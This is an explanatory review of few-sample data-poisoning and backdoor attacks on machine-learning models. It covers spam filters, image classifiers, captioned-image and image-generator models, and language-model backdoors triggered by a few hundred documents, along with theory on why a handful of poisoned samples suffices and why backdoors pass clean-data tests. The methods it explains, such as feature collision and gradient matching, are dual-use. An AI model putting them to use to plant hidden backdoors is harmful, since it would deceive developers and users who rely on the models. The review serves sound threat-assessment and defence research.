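# Few-sample attacks on machine-learning models: why they are easy to demonstrate and what they imply for defence

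## What a few-sample attack is and how its success is measured

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote, so anyone who supplies some of those examples has some influence over it. In a few-sample attack, the attacker makes a model do something its owner did not want by controlling a handful of training examples among thousands or billions, or by sending a modest number of inputs to the finished model. These attacks are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject published between 2021 and July 2024.

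Most few-sample attacks work by poisoning. A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to change the trained model's behaviour. Whether a few poisoned samples can affect a model trained on very many clean ones depends on how the model learns from its examples.

### How training turns examples into behaviour

A neural network, the kind of model behind image classifiers and chatbots, is a mathematical function F with adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. Given an input x, an image classifier outputs a probability for each possible label, and a language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A loss function L measures how far the output lies from the answer y that the training example supplies. Training looks for parameters that make the total loss over all n examples small:

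minimise over θ: L(F(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(F(xₙ; θ), yₙ)

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so training approaches a solution in steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the batch's average loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

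new θ = old θ − η × (average gradient over the batch)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A large model goes through many thousands of steps.

Every example in the batch contributes one term to that average, and the procedure treats poisoned and clean samples alike. One poisoned sample in a batch of 1,000 has a weight of one thousandth. Its effect would be negligible if the other 999 pushed the parameters the other way, but often they do not. For example, if the poisoned samples pair a rare pattern with a wrong label, clean examples that lack the pattern do little to undo the pairing, so the poisoned samples keep pushing the parameters in the same direction at each step. This argument is informal, and it fails for an attack that has to overturn something many clean examples support.

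### Where an attacker can intervene

An attacker can target a language model at four main points, two of them during training. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses text mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. Post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent, uses much smaller datasets. Developers often get examples for fine-tuning, one of these later stages, from outside contractors. An attacker might infiltrate those contractors, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less.

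The other two openings come after training and leave the parameters unchanged. Many deployed systems fetch web pages or company files at run time and add the text to the model's input, so an attacker can change the model's behaviour by planting text in one of those documents. An attacker can also query the finished model directly and use the answers to refine the next attempt. The number of inputs an attacker may send is called the query budget.

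A more powerful attacker controls the training procedure and hands the victim a finished model. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this model poisoning. In data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker supplies only data and the victim trains the model. The review found that researchers use just "poisoning" for both, which makes it harder for a reader to judge how easy an attack would be.

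### Three goals and the early attacks

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. An indiscriminate attack raises the model's error on ordinary inputs. A targeted attack causes an error on one or a few inputs that the attacker has chosen in advance. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. A backdoor usually requires more of the attacker, who must place the trigger in the training data and later in an input to the finished model.

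Spam filters were an early target because they retrain on mail that strangers send. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed tests from 2004 and 2005 and added one of his own. He flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained a single random word, hoping to dilute the scores of genuinely spammy words. The 341,700 messages he added got only 101 of 3,417 real spam messages past the filter. He concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable".

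Two years later, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, suggested that this verdict was too optimistic. It tested attacks with the opposite goal, getting legitimate mail blocked. The "dictionary attack" did general damage by sending emails full of ordinary words. The victim's filter, an open-source program called SpamBayes, trained on them as spam and came to treat ordinary words as suspicious. With 101 attack emails added to a training set of 10,000, the most effective practical version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages, enough for most users to give up on it. The paper also tested a targeted version, the "focused attack", which blocked one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam with words the attacker expected that email to contain.

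*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) replaced these attackers' guesses about which words would do harm with a calculation. A support vector machine is a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, and the boundary shifts smoothly as one training point moves. The attacker can therefore work out how moving the poisoned point slightly would change the error on a separate set of examples, move it in the direction that raises the error, retrain and repeat. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 clean training samples, one point crafted this way raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the displayed runs, much more than merely mislabelling a digit did.

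Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced backdoors in neural networks in *BadNets*. They took images of handwritten digits, added copies with one bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark, and gave the copies wrong labels. The network learned to classify digits normally and to mislabel them when the pixel was lit. In a second experiment, they used a small sticker as the trigger and labelled stop signs with the sticker as "speed limit". The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

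### Measuring success

Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack produces the behaviour the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, the test cases are inputs that contain the trigger, so a high rate alone doesn't show that the behaviour depends on the trigger. For example, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a language model to switch from English to German when a trigger appears. A model that always answered in German would have a perfect attack success rate even without a backdoor.

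Souly and colleagues also report two other figures. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, in this case by staying in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs that contain a pattern similar to the trigger. It shows how precise the backdoor is, which matters because users may accidentally set off a backdoor that responds to similar patterns. A covert backdoor needs both figures and the attack success rate to be high. When the payload is gibberish, success can't be measured with a simple yes-or-no count, so they measure how much less predictable the text becomes when the trigger is present.

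A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests because they do not contain the trigger. In the digit experiment where each digit's label moved up by one, the backdoored network's average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the clean network, yet it gave the attacker's label to over 99% of triggered images. A test on held-out data would have slightly favoured the backdoored network. Adding a few triggered images to the test would hardly help, because misclassifying one image in 10,000 lowers measured accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Language models behave similarly. When Souly and colleagues ran a backdoored model and its clean counterpart through eight standard benchmarks, no score differed by more than one point.

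General damage is much easier to notice because it lowers the figures that developers already watch. Targeted attacks, like backdoors, are harder to notice. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that measured how much each incoming email worsened the filter and discarded the harmful ones. In a small trial, it caught every dictionary-attack email without rejecting any ordinary spam, but it could not tell focused-attack emails from ordinary spam, because they affected how the filter would treat a message that had not yet arrived.

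Fendley and colleagues found that the literature uses "stealthiness" both for poisoned data that is hard to detect and for attacks that poison only a small fraction of the data. An attack can have either property without the other.

### Count and rate

The poison count is the number of poisoned samples in the training data. The poisoning rate is poisoned data as a share of all training data. If 250 documents in a collection of 100,000 are poisoned, the rate is 0.25%. In a collection of a billion, the same 250 documents give a rate of 0.000025%, ten thousand times lower, although the attacker has done the same work. At a fixed rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs 100 documents for the smaller collection and a million for the larger.

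Growing datasets protect the models trained on them if an attack's success depends on the rate of poisoned samples, but not if it depends on the count. In the second case, a larger dataset may even give the attacker more places to insert text. Souly and colleagues, who backdoored language models of several sizes with the same 250 documents, argue that success depends on the count.

The old spam filter shows how either answer can come about. SpamBayes gives each word w a raw spam score:

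P(w) = a ÷ (a + b)

Here a is the share of the training set's spam emails that contain the word, and b is the share of its legitimate emails that do. An ordinary word that appears in 5 of 5,000 spam emails and 50 of 5,000 legitimate ones scores 0.09. Adding 101 poisoned emails that contain the word and are labelled as spam raises its score to about 0.68. With ten times as much clean mail and the same 101 poisoned emails, the score reaches only 0.23. The poisoning rate matters here because a larger inbox provides more clean evidence about the word.

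Now take a word that appears in no clean email. Then b is zero, so once a poisoned email contains the word, P(w) is 1 however large the inbox. The filter tempers this score with a prior guess x, which carries the weight of s emails:

f(w) = [s × x + N(w) × P(w)] ÷ [s + N(w)]

N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, and in this case all of them are poisoned. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, ten poisoned emails bring the score to about 0.95, whether the inbox holds a thousand emails or a million, because only the count enters the formula. A backdoor's trigger, like this word, is usually absent from the clean training data. Neural networks do not count words, so this calculation does not show how they behave, but it suggests that an attack that adds a new association may scale quite differently from one that has to overcome an existing association.

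The poisoning rate also depends on the unit used to measure it. In one of the spam experiments, 204 attack emails made up 2% of the messages, but each contained a large part of a dictionary, so together they held about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. Measured in tokens, the poisoning rate was about 86%.

### Questions to put to a demonstration

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, controls and wants. Two attacks with the same success rate can pose very different risks if their threat models differ, so it helps to check what the attacker knew and controlled in any demonstration, how harmful the model's behaviour was and whether it survived later training.

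An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send queries. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. Biggio and colleagues assumed that their attacker knew the victim's training data, which they called "generally, an unrealistic assumption". They defended it as a worst-case analysis and noted that a real attacker could use similar data instead. That is reasonable for testing a defence, but it makes the reported error rate a poor guide to what an outsider would achieve. Partial knowledge can still be enough for an attack to succeed. In the focused attack on spam filters, an attacker who used 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000 and guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification 60% of the time.

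Attacks also differ in what the attacker controls besides the number of samples. The spam attackers could write the body of an email but not choose its header, and the victim always labelled their messages as spam. Some later attacks are "clean-label", meaning that every poisoned sample carries a label a human checker would accept. Vassilev and colleagues regard this as more realistic, but note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples. The attacker in *BadNets* had much more control, running the entire training process and able to change its settings. The digit backdoor worked with triggered images making up 10% of the training data, which is too many for a few-sample attack by any ordinary standard. *BadNets* is relevant here because it showed that accuracy tests can miss a backdoor.

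Harm tends to get less attention than success rate, partly because mild payloads are easier to measure. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the payload for their largest experiments because they could detect it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with dangerous requests is more worrying, but researchers can't measure it until after safety training, because before then the model has not learned to refuse such requests.

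Later training may also have weakened the backdoor by then. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layers of a backdoored American road-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The American network, which was backdoored to give triggered signs a random wrong label, had classified only 1.3% of them correctly. The retrained Swedish network classified 61.6% of triggered signs correctly, against 74.9% of clean ones, so the backdoor had survived in a much weaker form. When Gu and colleagues strengthened the backdoor before retraining, by multiplying the weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. An attacker who can only contribute training data cannot change the weights this way.

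## Proofs that one or a few poisoned samples can be enough

A simple average shows how one sample can outweigh many. If 999 people each report a number and the reports sum to zero, one more person can make the average 5 by reporting 5,000. That report has to be very large, and to hit 5 exactly the attacker must know the sum of the others. Proofs about one-sample poisoning extend the idea to simple machine-learning models, and researchers have more recently tried to prove such results without assuming that the attacker has this knowledge.

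*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gives the proof for linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and adding up the results. The trained weights are those at which the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Suppose the attacker wants training to produce different weights, α, and the gradients of the clean examples at α sum to G. Adding one example with gradient −G at α brings the sum to zero, and because the loss in linear regression is bowl-shaped, α then minimizes it.

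The attacker can always construct such an example by taking the input x = −G and giving it the label α·x − 1, where α·x is the model's prediction for x. The prediction is then too high by 1, so the gradient, which is the error times the input, equals −G. A similar construction works for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. One sample can therefore give the model any weights the attacker chooses, however many clean examples there are, provided the attacker knows all of them and can submit an input of any size. Hoang notes that a limit on the inputs, such as the fixed brightness range of a pixel, blocks this construction.

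*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) also proves a one-sample result for linear regression, but its demonstration on a linear classifier of handwritten digits needed many more poisoned samples. The attack used 2,000 poisoned data points against 60,000 honest ones to make the classifier label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2 and so on, which meant overturning labels that all the honest data supported.

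### A backdoor from one sample

A backdoor attack requires less, since the attacker does not care what the model does with clean inputs. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one sample can be enough even if the attacker has seen none of the clean data. Earlier theoretical results either assumed that the attacker knew all the clean data or required many poisoned samples.

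Their simplest case is a linear classifier with two labels, +1 and −1. An input x is a list of d numbers, which one can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. The classifier is another such list, f. It multiplies the matching entries of f and x, adds them up to get a score f·x, and answers +1 if the score is zero or more. Training minimises

½‖f‖² + C × [sum over all examples of max(0, 1 − y(f·x))]

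Here ‖f‖ is the length of f and y is the example's label. An example adds to the loss unless its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. The constant C sets how much this loss matters compared with keeping f short.

The attacker picks a direction at random and adds one sample, x_p, with length r in that direction and the label +1.

1. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given clean point. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular arrows and 1 for arrows that point the same way, is typically about 1/√d in size. Let τ be a value that this cosine very probably stays below, ignoring its sign, for every clean point. With 1,000 clean points and 2,000 dimensions, for example, τ = 0.1 works more than 99% of the time.

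2. Suppose that training has finished and the poisoned sample's score is still below 1. The sample then still adds to the loss, and it pulls f towards x_p with strength Cr². Each of the n clean points may pull the other way, but only with strength CτRr at most, where R is the length of the longest clean point. The preference for a short f adds a pull of less than 1. If Cr² is greater than 1 + CnτRr, moving f further towards x_p would reduce the loss, so training can't have finished after all. The trained classifier must therefore give the poisoned sample a score of at least 1.

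3. At test time, the attacker adds B times x_p to an input, where B is a limit on how far from zero the classifier's scores for clean inputs can be. The input's own score is at least −B and the addition contributes at least B, so the total is at least zero and the classifier answers +1. The same trigger works on every clean input.

Solving the inequality in the second step for r gives the length that the poisoned sample needs:

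r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Here, r is the length of the poisoned sample, n is the number of clean training points, τ is the limit on the cosine between the random direction and any clean point, R is the length of the longest clean point, and C is the weight on errors.

If n = 1,000, R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.1, then nτR is 100 and the bound is just over 100, so the poisoned sample must be about 100 times as long as the longest clean point. The trigger is B times longer still. With a million clean points and the same τ, the sample must be about 100,000 times as long as the longest of them. The poison count stays at one as the dataset grows, but the guarantee requires an increasingly extreme sample.

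When τ = 0, the bound shrinks to 1/√C and no longer depends on n. With C = 1 and R = 1, the poisoned sample need only be slightly longer than the longest clean point, however large the dataset is. τ is 0 when the clean data have no component in the attacker's direction, as with a pixel that is black in every image or a table column that is always zero, so no clean example counteracts the poisoned sample in that direction. The normally dark corner pixel in *BadNets* was close to this case.

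Peinemann and colleagues also prove that a backdoor in an unused direction leaves every prediction on clean data unchanged, so no test on clean data could reveal it. The training loss splits into two separate problems, one for the clean data and one for the poisoned sample, and the solution to the second has no effect on clean inputs. They checked this by adding a feature to real datasets, setting it to zero in every clean example, and comparing the clean and poisoned models on 100 test inputs. The predictions were identical to two decimal places.

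### What the attacker needs, and whether anyone would notice

The attacker in this proof doesn't need to see any training examples but does need to know n, R, C, B and the training algorithm. The required length rises with n and R, so an attacker who is unsure of them can guess high, though this makes the sample more conspicuous. When τ = 0, the attacker also needs to know a direction that the clean data leave unused.

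Peinemann and colleagues say they did not study whether a defender would notice the poisoned sample. In the first worked case, almost any check would catch it. For example, the sample is 100 times too long, so a filter that discards points much longer than the rest would remove it. Clipping inputs to a fixed range at test time would also weaken the trigger.

However, the bound is pessimistic. It allows for all n clean points pulling against the poisoned sample as strongly as possible, whereas in practice many pull the other way or, once correctly classified by a wide enough margin, not at all. In experiments on seven standard datasets, one poisoned sample was enough for a perfect attack success rate on the classification tasks, though in some cases it slightly reduced accuracy on clean data. For three of the seven datasets (spam emails described by word counts, small photographs, and voice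 recordings of people with Parkinson's disease), the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean point, so a filter based on length alone would have missed it. The trigger was harder to hide. It also stayed within the normal range for the spam data, but for the photographs it was about four times as long as the longest clean image, so every triggered image was at least about three times as long as the longest clean one.

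The theorem extends to neural networks built from ReLU layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights and replace negative results with zero. The proof tracks the angle between the poisoned sample and the clean points through each layer. This angle shrinks along the way. After the first layer, two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of about 0.32, so the clean data can counteract the poisoned sample even if the attacker started from a direction the clean data didn't use. The attacker has to compensate with a poisoned sample of larger magnitude. The proof also requires very wide layers, weights that stay close to their random starting values during training, and no bias terms (constants added at each layer). Without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, and the trigger relies on this property to amplify what the network has learned.

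### A required count that does not grow with the dataset

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, show that whether a learning problem allows a backdoor at all depends on a quantity they call memorization capacity, which Peinemann and colleagues call excess memorization capacity. Their result applies to an attacker who adds a trigger to ordinary examples and mislabels them, as in *BadNets*.

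A model may be more flexible than its task requires. Suppose that a set of inputs, such as emails containing a particular odd character, practically never occurs in ordinary data. If the learner could choose a classifier that gives this set either label while still classifying ordinary data correctly, it has room to memorise the set. Memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate sets that can be memorised at once, with every combination of labels possible.

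If the capacity is zero for the triggered inputs that the attacker is able to produce, no backdoor can meet Manoj and Blum's definition of success. If it is at least one, a backdoor exists, and the number of poisoned samples that guarantees it is, up to a constant factor,

m = (1/ε) × (V + log(1/δ))

In this formula, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. V is the VC dimension, which measures a model's flexibility as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. The formula does not include the size of the clean dataset.

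This is because the learner in this theory always finds a classifier that makes no mistakes on its training data. When there is spare capacity, some classifier fits both the clean and the poisoned samples, however much clean data is added. The classifier the learner chooses must therefore fit all m poisoned samples. By a standard result in learning theory, a classifier that fits enough random examples of a pattern will also classify most new examples of it correctly. The number needed depends on V, not on the rest of the training set. Since the poisoned samples follow the attacker's pattern, the classifier will give the attacker's label to most new inputs with that pattern.

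A fixed number of poisoned samples can still be large. A linear classifier with 1,000 features has a VC dimension of 1,001. If the attacker accepts a 10% failure rate on triggered inputs and a 5% chance that the whole attack fails, the formula gives about 10,000 samples, leaving out its unspecified constant factor. That would be ten times the size of a clean dataset of 1,000 examples but 0.001% of a dataset of one billion. Peinemann and colleagues need only one sample because their attacker can choose how extreme it is, while Manoj and Blum's poisoned samples are ordinary examples with a trigger added.

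If a linear classifier has 1,000 features but the clean data vary in only 200 independent directions, its spare capacity is at least 800, so an attacker could install 800 separate backdoors. When the unused directions greatly outnumber the used ones, a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker does not need to know which directions are unused. A linear classifier has no spare capacity if the clean data fill a solid region without gaps and triggered inputs have to stay inside it.

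Filling the gaps doesn't help if the model is more flexible. Suppose that inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, clean data cover the whole interval and the correct label changes twice along it. A model that is allowed ten changes has eight to spare. It can use two of them to flip the label at a single isolated point and flip it back, which has practically no effect on clean accuracy. Eight spare changes are enough to do this at four points, so the model's capacity is at least four.

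### General damage depends on the rate

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything can't use spare capacity in this way, because the clean examples counteract the poisoned ones. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study how much a model's loss on clean data rises when a share ε of its training data is poisoned (this ε is different from the one in the previous formula). They prove that in smooth settings the increase is normally proportional to ε² when ε is small.

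A model with one parameter θ shows why. Let the clean loss be ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and let the loss on the poisoned data be ½(θ − a)², which is lowest at θ = a. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε) × ½θ² + ε × ½(θ − a)²

The minimum is at θ = εa, where the clean loss is ½ε²a². The poison moves the parameter in proportion to ε, but the clean loss has zero slope at its minimum, so for small moves it increases only with the square of the distance. The theorem covers models with many parameters as long as the loss functions are smooth and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction from its minimum.

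Under this law, a fixed number of poisoned samples quickly loses its effect as the dataset grows. Ten times as much clean data makes the poisoning rate about ten times lower and the damage about a hundred times smaller. Hoang's one-sample attack does not contradict this, because the law assumes that the kind of poison stays the same, which fixes a, whereas Hoang's attacker can use a more extreme sample when the dataset is larger.

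Real language models did not follow the law. Halder and colleagues trained models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text, adding poisoned sequences at a range of token rates. In these sequences, a trigger was followed by either gibberish or French. To measure how well the models predicted clean text, they used perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to ε^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and during training.

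The exponent determines how much a defender gains from dilution. If the poisoning rate falls tenfold, the damage falls a hundredfold when the exponent is 2, tenfold when it is 1, and only about threefold when it is ½. Halder and colleagues suggest that the smooth theory fails because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, and because training stops before the model has fully learned from them. They built a regression model with both properties and solved it exactly. In one version, the exponent is 1 when there is ample data for each parameter and ½ when data are scarce, because a feature may then appear in only a few clean examples and a single poisoned one can dominate it.

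This explanation is plausible but unproven for language models. Halder and colleagues say the link rests on modelling assumptions that future work would have to establish. A sum of a linear and a quadratic term can also look like a fractional power over a limited range of poisoning rates, so the fitted curves do not show which mechanism is at work. The experiments used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do, and the law may change at very low rates. Still, damage rose with the poisoning rate over the range they tested, so dilution offers some protection against this kind of attack.

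### From simple models to large ones

These theorems are most useful for refuting general claims. A single counterexample is enough to show that an attacker doesn't always need to control some minimum share of the training data. A proof that a tiny share is harmless therefore has to add a condition, such as a limit on how extreme a sample can be or a model with no spare capacity. The proofs also give a reason to look for weaknesses in models that do have spare capacity. Large networks probably have it, because they can memorise many odd examples, but it takes experiments to find out how easily an attacker can use it.

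The numbers in these proofs don't carry over to language models. An attacker who writes text can choose the words but can't make the vector that represents a word 100 times as long, and the one-sample proof relies on that kind of scaling. Most language models also rescale their internal values at every layer, so a larger input doesn't give a proportionally larger output. One sample does not seem to be enough in practice either, since Souly and colleagues succeeded with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100.

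Manoj and Blum's formula is of little use for estimating how many poisoned samples an attack needs. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of parameters, so for a model with billions of parameters the formula would give billions of poisoned samples. A backdoor from 250 documents is consistent with this, because the formula gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. The formula also assumes a learner that makes no mistakes on its training data, which is realistic for many image classifiers but not for a language model trained on most of its text about once.

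Researchers have to check case by case how well a simple model predicts the behaviour of a large one. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) analyses a regression model in which the attacker contaminates a fixed proportion of one class, and reports strong agreement with experiments. The quadratic law for general damage follows from assumptions that look mild, but it failed when Halder and colleagues tested it on language models. The backdoor theorems describe a model at the end of a single round of training, so they do not guarantee that the backdoor would survive post-training.

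## Experiments on image models

The attacker in *BadNets* ran the whole training process. Later the same year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that someone with far less control could plant a backdoor in a face-recognition network. This attacker knew nothing about the network's design or its training data and could only add a few labelled images, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. The dataset held about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

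In the simplest version, the attacker makes five slightly noisy copies of one face photograph and labels them as someone else. In ten repetitions, the trained network identified the photograph and fresh noisy copies of it as that other person every time. Another version uses a pair of glasses as the trigger, so that the network identifies anyone wearing them as the target person. The attacker draws the glasses faintly on the poisoned images, to escape notice, and at full strength on the test images. With purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave an attack success rate above 90% and barely changed accuracy on clean images. With large black-framed glasses, the same number gave a rate of only 7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the face.

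They also tested the attack with real sunglasses, worn by five volunteers. Forty poisoned images were enough for a perfect success rate with two of the volunteers, but even 200 were not enough with the other three.

The 57 poisoned images were about 0.01% of the dataset. But the dataset had only about 470 images per person on average, so they made up roughly a tenth of the images labelled as the target.

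### One correctly labelled image

A human checker could catch the attack on faces because the labels are wrong. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that avoids this weakness by using only correctly labelled ("clean-label") images. It also has no trigger. The attacker picks one target image in advance, such as a photograph of a fish, and aims to make the trained model classify it as a dog.

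The method exploits the way a deep classifier works. The earlier layers turn an image x into a list of numbers f(x), called its features, and the last layer draws boundaries between classes in the space of features. Two images can look quite different to a person and still have nearly the same features. The attacker starts from an ordinary dog photograph b and looks for an image x that minimises

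‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target image. The first term pulls the features of x towards those of the fish, the second keeps the picture close to the original dog, and β sets the balance between them. The result is a feature collision, an image that a checker would label "dog" but lies beside the fish in feature space. When the victim trains the last layer to classify this image as a dog, the boundary moves, and the fish ends up on the dog side too.

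Shafahi and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on a pretrained network, freezing the earlier layers and training only the last one on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. They made 1,099 attempts, each with a different target image and a single poisoned image, and all of them succeeded. Test accuracy fell by 0.2% on average, from 99.5%.

A pretrained feature extractor makes one sample this powerful for two reasons. Its layers are often public and stay fixed, so the attacker can work out where the poisoned image will lie in feature space before the victim starts training. The last layer also had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poisoned one. This is the spare capacity in Manoj and Blum's theory. With more examples than weights, a perfect fit is no longer certain, and Shafahi and colleagues say a 100% success rate is not generally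 possible when a victim reuses a pretrained network.

A frozen feature extractor does not help every attack. When Chen and colleagues repeated their face experiments on a pretrained network, a backdoor triggered by a random-noise pattern needed only 11 poisoned images, but the one triggered by purple sunglasses needed 230 to pass a 90% success rate.

The single-image attack failed once Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers train. The network adjusted its early layers until the poisoned image had the features of its own class again, while the target's features stayed the same. They overcame this with 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target, and the attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the wrong label was "dog". These tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes. The attacked network had still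 been trained beforehand and went through only ten more passes over the data, which made it easier to attack than a network trained from scratch.

### Networks trained from scratch

If the victim starts training from random parameters, the attacker has no fixed features to collide with. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) was the first clean-label attack to work in this setting. It simulated a few training steps to see how changing the poisoned images would affect the resulting network, and averaged over many partly trained networks. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) put the computation this required at almost 9,000 passes of ordinary training, and proposed a method that needs less computation, called gradient matching.

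Suppose that the attacker could simply insert the target image with the wrong label. Each training step would then move the parameters in the direction that makes the wrong label more likely. A checker would notice such an image, so the attacker instead makes small changes to correctly labelled images until their gradients, taken together, point the same way:

gradient of L(F(target; θ), wrong label) ≈ average gradient of L(F(poisoned image; θ), its own label)

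A victim who lowers the loss on the poisoned images then also lowers the loss on the wrong label for the target, without ever training on the target. The attacker can match the gradients only at one set of parameters, taken from a clean model, so the attack depends on the match carrying over to the parameters the victim's model passes through. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment between the two gradients during training and found that, on average, it stayed positive throughout.

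On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and an 18-layer network, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, against 42.5% for *MetaPoison* and about 1% for feature collision. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the images gave a success rate of 80%. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded one poisoned ImageNet dataset to a Google service that trains models for customers without revealing the models' design. In five runs, the wrong label was the top prediction once and among the top five every time.

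These attacks use few samples only relative to the whole dataset. On ImageNet, 0.05% is more than 500 images, all taken from the class that the attacker wants the target mistaken for. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 0.05% of the dataset is about half of one class. To have a particular otter classified as a Labrador, the attacker would have to alter about half of the Labrador photographs. In the CIFAR-10 test, the 500 images were a tenth of their class.

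### Models trained on captioned images

Some newer image models learn from captions instead of labels. In contrastive learning, one network turns images into lists of numbers and another does the same for captions. Training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together and pushes those for mismatched pairs apart. The trained model can then classify a picture by finding the closest caption, such as "a photo of a dog". Developers collect the pairs from the web without human review, so an attacker can attach any caption to any image and has less need for captions that match their images.

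Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested few-sample attacks on a dataset of 3 million captioned images. They added three copies of a target image with captions describing a wrong class, chosen from 1,000, and 40% of the models trained on the data assigned the image to that class. They also tested a backdoor attack by putting a small patch on 300 images, and it had a success rate of about 50%.

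The figure of three images comes from a narrow test. The models misclassified the same picture that the attacker had inserted, after they had been trained on it 30 times. The experiment therefore shows that a model can memorise one picture with a wrong description, but it does not show whether the model would also misclassify a new photograph of the same object.

The backdoor experiments give more evidence about the effect of scale. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset held 50,000 images or 3 million, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, it stayed strong up to a million images and weakened at two and three million. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with one million parameters and always worked on one with 30 million. Carlini and Terzis published these results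 four years before Souly and colleagues reported that a near-constant number of poisoned samples was enough to backdoor language models. However, the results with 75 images suggest that the number needed may still rise slowly as the dataset grows.

### Image generators

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on models that generate pictures from text. The attack changes what the model draws for an ordinary word, without a trigger, so that a user who asks for a dog gets a cat. It has to overcome the effect of every clean picture of a dog in the training data, which looks hopeless with only a few samples.

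Shan and colleagues point out that a dataset contains fewer clean examples of any one word than its size suggests. They counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used set of 600 million captioned images. "Dog" appeared in about 0.1% of captions, and more than 92% of nouns appeared in fewer than 0.04%. Their attack reuses the idea of feature collision. Each poisoned image looks like a dog and has a caption about a dog, but its features are those of a typical cat.

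With 50 such images the attack succeeded 70–80% of the time, and with 200 it succeeded more than 84% of the time. Attacks using plainly mislabelled images needed 500 to 1,000 of them. When the attacker made the poisoned images with a different generator from the victim's, an attack with 200 images still succeeded at least 72% of the time.

Most of these tests continued training a pretrained generator on 100,000 new images. A word that appears in 0.1% of captions would have only about 100 clean images in that update, so the poisoned images could match or outnumber them. When Shan and colleagues trained a generator from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed for 90% success rose in proportion to the number of clean images related to the word, and averaged about 2% of it. The pretrained generators had originally been trained on an average of 986,000 related images per concept. If the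 2% figure held at that scale, poisoning the original training run would take about 20,000 images per concept, although this extrapolates well beyond the range they tested.

So the number of poisoned samples needed to redefine a common word grows with the dataset, while Carlini and Terzis's 300-image backdoor remained as effective when the dataset grew. The spam-filter arithmetic suggested the same difference between overturning an existing association and adding a new one.

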